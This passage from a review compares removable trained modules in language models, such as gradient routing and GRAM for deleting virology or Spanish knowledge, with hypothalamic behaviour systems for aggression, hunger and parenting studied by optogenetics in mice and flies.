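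Routing can also collect knowledge that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry in a language model's residual stream, that entry also came to promote "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful for a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled examples of that subject, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

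They then tried to remove knowledge of virology from a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. During training they routed 20 words, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much higher the loss was just after they deleted those neurons, and after some further training.

| Text | Deletion alone | After further training |
|---|---|---|
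| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General web pages | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone hurt the model more on general text than on biology, multiplying its perplexity by about 7 on web pages and by 5.4 on biology. The selective effect appeared only after the researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text. They then trained it on two biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. After both rounds of training, perplexity was about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above on web pages. The effect on biology was almost as large when they ignored the 20 routed words.

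An ordinary lesion test would therefore have missed this module. Since general performance returned quickly, most general knowledge had probably survived outside the deleted neurons, but the later layers relied on those neurons' usual activity. To check this, an experimenter could delete an equal number of random neurons, apply the same repair and compare the remaining losses.

### Training the network to work without the part

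Later methods address this problem by switching off the removable part for some training examples, so the network learns to work without it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) sets aside one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge to be removed. The training rule for each example depends on its label.

| Example | Removable part during processing | Weights that change |
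|---|---|---|
| Labelled as knowledge to remove | On | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as knowledge to keep | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

They used this rule to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they filtered the training data, training one model without the biology articles and another without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the model with its removable part deleted was worse at biology than either filtered model. Articles on other subjects often contain some biology, which probably explains why deletion removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. The method needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

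A lesion might only hide an ability that another part could easily restore. Shilov and colleagues tested for this by retraining the lesioned model on biology. It needed 350 steps to match a model trained on everything, the same number as the model trained on more strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology and then "unlearned" it by fine-tuning needed only 50. This suggests that deletion left little biology knowledge behind, although the lesioned model's slightly weaker general performance may account for some of the delay.

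They measured leakage in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label and could change any weight. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect remained in the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters. Gradient measurements supported absorption, since Spanish text mainly changed the removable part even without a mask.

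Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several modules in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds small feed-forward blocks beside the main one in each layer, and the layer's output is

*h*_out = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*_in),

where *E*ᵢ is a block and *m*ᵢ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. An example about virology also turns on the virology block and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only part of the time. On general text the extra blocks are usually off, though sometimes a random one is on so that the model learns to work either way.

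Each score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a model trained on children's stories, one topic scored 0.61 with its block off, meaning the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65, because other stories teach most of the same language. The 0.61 therefore doesn't indicate that removal failed. On the main set of stories, the model scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

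The same approach worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed much like a model trained on filtered data, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size. However, each of the largest sizes had only one run, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score for the subject it kept did not fit the trend. When half of the training data had no labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as safe to learn from.

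Mixture-of-experts models may be well suited to modules that can be removed cleanly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed.

### Do ablation tests find modules that training put there?

GRAM is the clearest case of training that produced cleanly removable modules. In the model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues turned on one of the four topic blocks at a time. Performance on that block's topic stayed close to normal while performance on the others fell, so the damage depended on which blocks were missing, not on one topic being more fragile. In a dose-response test, gradually raising a block's output from zero to full strength restored performance on its topic and left general performance unchanged.

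Even so, a virology block does not contain the whole ability to write about viruses. It relies on the main block for grammar and general science, and in the larger experiments half of the specialist batches also updated the main block. The test shows that the extra block supplies most of what the model gains from specialist text, but the block would fail a strict sufficiency test, in which it had to work alone.

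The results are also better evidence about loss than about skills. A model can predict virology papers badly because it lacks their vocabulary, even if it can still reason about an infection described in plain words. Roland and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated on a small number of specialist tokens. Tests with practical questions would show how much ability the model also lost.

These experiments make lesions in ordinary networks easier to interpret, but they do not directly test the methods for finding modules, because the experimenters knew which weights to remove. A harder test would hide the location of a GRAM block from a second team and ask them to find it with a localizer or attribution patching. Negative results must also be interpreted carefully, because in an ordinary network, as in the virology experiment, a lesion can damage everything even when much of the knowledge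 in the lesioned part concerns one subject.

Filtered models give a reasonable estimate of how much clean removal of a subject should harm related abilities. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out only biology articles also made a model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Removing a perfect biology module should probably do the same, so some damage to related abilities does not rule out a functional module.

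## How do animals' discrete behaviour systems differ?

Roland and colleagues could switch off their virology block cleanly because they had fixed its place in the network before training. Genes similarly put particular types of neuron in much the same place in the hypothalamus of every member of a species. This small region at the base of the brain helps regulate hunger, body temperature, sex and fighting. Activating one type of neuron there can trigger a whole series of actions that the animal never had to learn. These are probably the clearest coordinated behaviour packages anyone has found, so they are a useful standard for claims about packages in networks.

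### From electrodes to light

In the 1920s the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess began implanting fine wires in cats' brains and passing weak currents through them while the animals were awake and moving freely. At some points in and around the hypothalamus, the current made a calm cat raise its fur, hiss and strike at whoever stood nearby. At other points it made cats eat or settle down to sleep. The current produced recognisable behaviours rather than mere twitches, along with the bodily changes that normally accompany those behaviours.

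Later researchers used electrical stimulation to produce aggression in rats, monkeys and chickens, according to the review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*. But the current also excites passing fibres from neurons elsewhere, so none of these experiments could show which neurons were responsible.

Optogenetics largely avoids this problem. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive channel into neurons at the chosen spot, and light from an implanted optical fibre makes those neurons fire. Experimenters can restrict the channel to neurons that make a particular protein, which marks one cell type. Other genes let them silence or kill the same cells.

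### Neurons that start a fight

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues used optogenetics to activate neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl). This region is about 0.7 millimetres long in mice, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*. When a male mouse was alone, activating these neurons did little except occasionally make him explore. When a female or castrated male was in the cage, 11 of 16 males attacked it within four or five seconds, which males rarely do without stimulation. Two of eight males attacked an inflated glove, and six of eight attacked it when the experimenters moved it.

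The mouse still had to find, approach and bite its target, so the light did not trigger a fixed sequence of movements. Other parts of the brain presumably worked out how to do this. The VMHvl therefore seems to select the behaviour more than produce it, and a part that switches a network's persona might do the same. Light caused no attacks in five mice whose light-sensitive neurons lay only in the regions surrounding the VMHvl. When neighbouring parts of the same nucleus contained at least as many of these neurons as the VMHvl, the mice froze or fled instead.

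To test whether aggression requires the VMHvl, Lin and colleagues gave 33 male mice a channel that stops neurons from firing when a drug opens it. After the drug, the mice took longer to attack and fought for less time, and a quarter did not attack at all. They still balanced on a rotating rod and mounted females as before. Eight days later their aggression had returned to its earlier level. The effect was larger in mice with more silenced neurons in the back half of the VMHvl, but not in mice with more in surrounding regions.

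Lin and colleagues call the VMHvl neurons necessary and sufficient for aggression, but most of the mice still attacked after silencing, perhaps because some of these neurons lacked the channel or because neurons elsewhere also contribute. Biologists usually call neurons "sufficient" for a behaviour if activating them triggers it. In a trained network, this corresponds to steering rather than to ablating all the other neurons.

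### Neurons for hunger

Feeding depends on a group of hypothalamic neurons that make agouti-related peptide (AgRP). In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte and colleagues (2011) used pulses of light to activate only about 800 of these neurons, and the mice began eating voraciously within minutes, without training. Stimulation made them eat rather than drink. The response grew with the number of neurons activated, the frequency of the pulses and the duration of stimulation.

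Activating a second type of neuron, which makes the protein POMC, reduced food intake and body weight. The two types are intermingled, so an electrode or a surgical lesion would affect both. The experimenters could separate them only by genetic markers, which shows that a behaviour system need not occupy its own brain region. Silencing AgRP neurons stops mice from eating and can starve them, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*.

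### How parenting divides into smaller parts

Virgin male laboratory mice usually attack pups, whereas virgin females and fathers usually look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found that parenting activates neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Many of these active neurons make a small protein called galanin. They used a toxin gene to kill about 60% of the galanin neurons there.

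Among males that lost more than half of these neurons, only 2 of 14 behaved as parents three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 controls. The males with these losses spent less time crouching over pups, grooming them and building nests, and retrieved fewer pups. Virgin females with similar losses also became less maternal, and many attacked pups. The males moved normally and still fought other males, although they mounted females less.

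This is strong evidence that the neurons control a package of actions, because several distinct actions declined together while some unrelated behaviour survived. As a control, Wu and colleagues killed a similar number of neurons of another type in the same area, and parenting, mating and fighting between males all remained normal. So the damage depended on which type of neuron died, not just on how many died or where they were.

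Activating the galanin neurons with light had the opposite effect on pup attacks. Virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without light, but the light prevented attacks in 16 of 18 trials. It also made the males groom the pups.

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the galanin neurons form largely separate pools, each sending signals to a different part of the brain. The researchers activated three pools one at a time by shining light on the ends of their fibres.

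| Destination of the fibres | Behaviour towards pups | Crossing a barrier to reach pups | Behaviour towards adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain | More grooming and sniffing, and fewer attacks by virgin males | No change | No change |
| Ventral tegmental area, which is involved in reward | No change | More crossings | No change |
| Medial amygdala, which processes social scents | Little change | No change | Males fought less, and females investigated male intruders less |

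In virgin females, silencing the fibres to the periaqueductal grey reduced grooming, while silencing those to the ventral tegmental area reduced barrier crossing. Silencing either set left the other behaviour intact, a double dissociation. When Kohl and colleagues activated the fibres to the ventral tegmental area in virgin males, the males crossed the barrier more often but still attacked the pups on the other side. The drive to reach pups is therefore separable from the tendency to care for them.

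Parenting thus depends on a shared group of neurons, and separate subsets of that group control different parts of the behaviour. A similar result in a language model would be that one group of neurons controls a hostile persona, with one subset making the model rude and another making it dishonest.

### Courtship neurons in male flies

In fruit flies, a small cluster of neurons called P1 has a similar role in courtship. Males have roughly 20 on each side of the brain, and females normally have none. Activating them can make a male chase another fly and extend a wing to produce a courtship song, while silencing them reduces courtship. In 2008, Ken-ichi Kimura and colleagues produced females that had P1 neurons, and these females often courted other females as males do. Their brains were otherwise largely female, so the female brain probably already contains much of the circuitry for male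 courtship.

P1 neurons affect aggression as well as courtship. In 2015, Eric Hoopfer and colleagues found that activating 8 to 10 of them could make males fight. Weak activation was enough to promote aggression, but wing extension required stronger activation. During strong stimulation, the males extended their wings and fought less, but after it stopped they fought more. The tendency to fight could last for minutes.

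### One group of neurons, several behaviours

Attack neurons in mice also affect more than one behaviour. *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2014) narrowed the search within the VMHvl to neurons with an oestrogen receptor called Esr1. Strong activation of these neurons caused attack, while weaker activation made males sniff other mice closely and mount both males and females. As the researchers increased the light used to activate the neurons, a male could switch from investigating and mounting to attacking within one encounter.

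Brighter light made more neurons fire and made each neuron more active on average. The experiment therefore could not show whether the same neurons cause mounting at low activity and attack at high activity, or whether attack depends on additional neurons that respond only to bright light.

The mounting may also be part of aggression. Karigo, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Distinct hypothalamic control of same- and opposite-sex mounting behaviour in mice* (2020) that males usually make ultrasonic calls when they mount females but are silent when they mount other males. Activating Esr1 neurons in the VMHvl promoted silent mounting, whereas activating a group of neurons in the MPOA promoted mounting with calls. So the weak stimulation in Lee and colleagues' experiment may have produced mild aggression rather than sexual behaviour. If so, the neurons control a single state that produces different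 actions as it intensifies, and an experimenter who scored only the actions would underestimate how specialised the neurons are.

Other evidence suggests that mating and fighting in males do overlap in the VMHvl. In 2013 the neuroscientist Cindy Yang and her colleagues killed the VMHvl neurons that carry a progesterone receptor, which are almost the same set as those with Esr1. Males then mated and fought less. Lin and colleagues had found no effect on mounting, perhaps because they silenced a different and incomplete set of neurons, or silenced them only temporarily.

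The division is clearer in females. The review *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes two groups of Esr1 neurons in the VMHvl, one that also has the receptor Cckar and one that does not. Silencing the group with Cckar greatly reduced lordosis, the posture with which a female accepts a male, but did not affect pup retrieval or maternal aggression. Silencing the group without Cckar abolished maternal aggression but did not affect lordosis. A finer marker can therefore show that an apparent single module with two functions is actually two modules.

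Even a good marker may match a function only loosely. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, between 33% and 44% of the MPOA neurons active during parenting made galanin, and only 17% to 27% of the galanin neurons were active. The ablation therefore killed many neurons that had no detectable part in parenting and spared many that may have had one. Genetic background also matters. Activating the VMHvl makes females of one mouse strain attack but promotes sexual behaviour in another, according to *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass*.

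A marked group of neurons may also carry its signal in a direction across the group's combined activity. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) reports such a direction in the VMHvl. Activity along this direction changed slowly, over tens of seconds, and tended to rise as an encounter became more aggressive. Saha and colleagues' argument that functional structure can be missed when units are studied one at a time may therefore also apply within an animal's behaviour system. However, these recordings do not show that removing the direction would stop the aggression.

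### Widespread activity and the effects of sudden silencing

Recordings from the whole brain show activity related to a single task in many areas, although a stimulation experiment can give the impression that one small area is mostly responsible for a behaviour. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, published recordings of more than 620,000 neurons in 279 brain areas from 139 mice. The mice had learned to turn a wheel to show on which side a visual pattern appeared. Signals about the pattern began mainly in visual areas, but activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere.

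These recordings do not contradict the experiments on attack or parenting, because they concern a learned task and show where information is present rather than which areas the mouse needs. But if activity across the brain accompanies even a simple decision, activity alone is a poor guide to a behaviour module's boundaries.

Silencing can also mislead, because it disturbs areas that the experimenter did not target. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared sudden, temporary silencing with permanent lesions. Silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned movement, and silencing the area Nif in zebra finches disrupted their song. After permanent lesions to the same areas, however, the rats recovered the movement and the finches recovered their song.

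The researchers traced the discrepancy in the birds to HVC, another area that controls song and receives signals from Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity. After a permanent lesion, HVC returned to normal within days, and the song recovered over the same period. The bird could therefore sing without Nif, even though sudden silencing made Nif seem essential. Reardon (2015) reports in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that the optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth was not surprised, because the brain operates on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

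Permanent lesions aren't automatically better, because other areas may take over the lost function. Agreement between the two methods is more convincing than either result alone. Recording from areas outside the target also helps, but many optogenetic studies don't do this, according to Watkins de Jong (2023).

A trained network with frozen weights cannot adjust over several days, so every ablation resembles sudden silencing. Brief retraining after the ablation, as in Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, allows a recovery somewhat like the birds'.

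### Why the brain's language network is a different kind of module

The systems for attack, hunger and parenting are different from the human brain networks that Han and colleagues compared with language models. Those networks are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and neuroscientists usually identify them with localizers rather than by activating a marked cell type and watching which behaviour follows.

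Their location is also less fixed. Han and colleagues note that language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people but on the right in some, with no apparent loss of ability. They also cite people who had a whole hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy and developed nearly normal cognition with the remaining one. By contrast, most of the mice that lost over half of a particular group of galanin neurons no longer looked after pups.

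So even a perfect match between a language model and the cortical networks would not show that the model has anything like an attack system. Language and arithmetic are skills, whereas an attack system changes which actions an animal takes and how readily it takes them. A part of the model that switches its persona would be a closer parallel, but only in that both affect several behaviours at once.

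### Where the comparison with trained networks breaks down

The table compares the animal systems with parts of a typical language model or other trained network.

| | Animal behaviour systems | Parts of a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cell types with genetic markers | Learned weights |
| Position | Much the same in every member of the species | Fixed by layer, but arbitrary within it |
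| Lasting state | Hormones, slow chemical signals and changing connections | Earlier text or a recurrent hidden state |
| Competition | Groups of neurons suppress one another | Depends on what training produced |
| Costs | Energy and physical wiring | Usually no penalty for using more neurons |
| Before learning | Much of the system is present | Weights usually start at random |

Genetic markers make animal experiments easier to repeat, because a laboratory can activate AgRP neurons in a new mouse without first searching for the neurons that make it eat. A neuron in a trained network has an exact position, but the neuron in the same position in a network trained from different starting weights may do something else. Researchers therefore have to repeat the search in each network and compare what the selected neurons do, as Lillian and colleagues did with five robot controllers.

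The VMHvl lies at a particular place between other brain regions, and its neurons need physical fibres to reach their targets. In most artificial networks, the distance between neurons matters little. Shuffling the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change the output. A module in a transformer therefore need not form a compact patch and might be spread through many layers.

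Hormones and other slow signals can change what an animal's behaviour system does without any new command from outside. Leptin and ghrelin, hormones that reflect the body's energy supply, help adjust the activity of AgRP neurons. *Make war not love* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how virgin female mice are sexually receptive to males, whereas nursing mothers attack them. Connections can change too. The fibres from the Cckar neurons to one of their main targets increase around the fertile phase of the female's cycle.

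These states can outlast the activity that caused them. AgRP neurons become much less active when a hungry mouse finds food, often before its first bite. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes that their earlier activity has a lasting effect that drives eating. The 2019 study of AgRP neurons attributed this effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger the neurons release. An experimenter who silenced the neurons only during the meal might wrongly conclude that they had little to do with hunger.

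A language model has no hormones, and its weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. It can remain hostile for many replies because the hostile prompt and its own earlier replies are still in the text it processes. To test for a lasting internal state, experimenters could briefly steer the model into a persona, replace the resulting text with neutral text, process that text afresh and see whether the persona remained. An ordinary transformer should lose the persona, because nothing from the steered run would be left. A recurrent network could keep it in its hidden state.

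Competition is easier to see in animals, perhaps because one body cannot fight and mate at the same time. Of 18 VMHvl neurons that responded selectively to males, 14 became less active than usual when the mouse met a female. By stimulating the VMHvl with light, Lin and colleagues made males attack females in over 80% of trials before mounting, but the same light often failed during mating. When the light was four times as strong, five of seven males attacked during mating. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the VMHvl and MPOA send fibres to each other. Karigo and colleagues' results suggest that these connections help each area suppress the behaviour that the other promotes.

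A language model can be rude and dishonest in the same sentence, so its behaviours need not exclude each other. Its possible next tokens compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, but that does not require separate groups of neurons to inhibit each other. A closer parallel to animals' behaviour systems would be a pair of persona parts that each weakened the other when active. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found are not a close parallel, since they oppose part of the signal for one answer instead of switching between whole behaviours.

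Greater neural activity also uses more energy in brains, but usually not in trained networks. Neural activity accounts for roughly 20% of the human body's energy use, and Han and colleagues describe an older proposal that specialisation saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet during any one task. A standard transformer does essentially the same calculations whether a neuron's output is large or zero, and its training objective does not penalise the number of active neurons. If language models divide skills among neurons anyway, specialisation does not require pressure to save energy. That pressure may still have influenced brains, and interference between tasks may matter in both brains and language models.

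That argument was about the cortex, and energy probably matters less for something as small as the VMHvl. A more obvious benefit of a dedicated attack or feeding system is that the behaviour works the first time the animal needs it. Aponte and colleagues' mice ate without having learned to associate the light with food. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males with an impaired vomeronasal organ, which detects social scents, usually did not attack pups, and many looked after them. So the neural circuits for parenting were present before these males had mated, though normal virgin males suppress them.

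In an ordinary network, training has to create any functional module. Natural selection also shaped animals' behaviour systems over many generations, so it is not quite accurate to contrast them with network modules as inherited versus learned. Training combines some of the effects that evolution, development and individual learning have separately in an animal, which makes it harder to say whether a network's module corresponds to an instinct or to a skill that an animal acquires during its life.

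### How smooth differences can produce separate modules

Discrete modules can arise from gradual differences, so genes do not have to specify each module separately. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete described how this can happen in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (2025). Their main example was the grid-cell system, which helps an animal track its position. A grid cell fires at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. The spacing increases in a few distinct steps across the system, although many properties of the neurons change smoothly.

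Khona and colleagues call their proposed mechanism peak selection. Local interactions between neurons favour several possible patterns of activity, and a smooth gradient changes which pattern is strongest. In a simplified example, one pattern grows at a rate of 1 − *x* and another at a rate of *x*, where *x* increases from 0 to 1 along a strip of tissue. Both rates change smoothly, but if the faster-growing pattern takes over at each point, the first fills one half of the strip and the second fills the other, with a sharp boundary at the midpoint.

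The model predicts that the spacings of neighbouring grid modules have ratios close to those of consecutive whole numbers, such as 3 to 2 or 4 to 3, which fits the available measurements well. The number of modules and their basic properties also change little when most of the model's settings change. This is evidence for the mechanism, but not yet a direct test of how a real brain develops.

The mechanism would not apply directly to an ordinary transformer, whose neurons have no physical neighbours within a layer and no gradient running across them. It might work in artificial networks with local connections and units that vary gradually. Even there, researchers would have to ablate the units on each side of a sharp boundary to learn whether it separated different functions.
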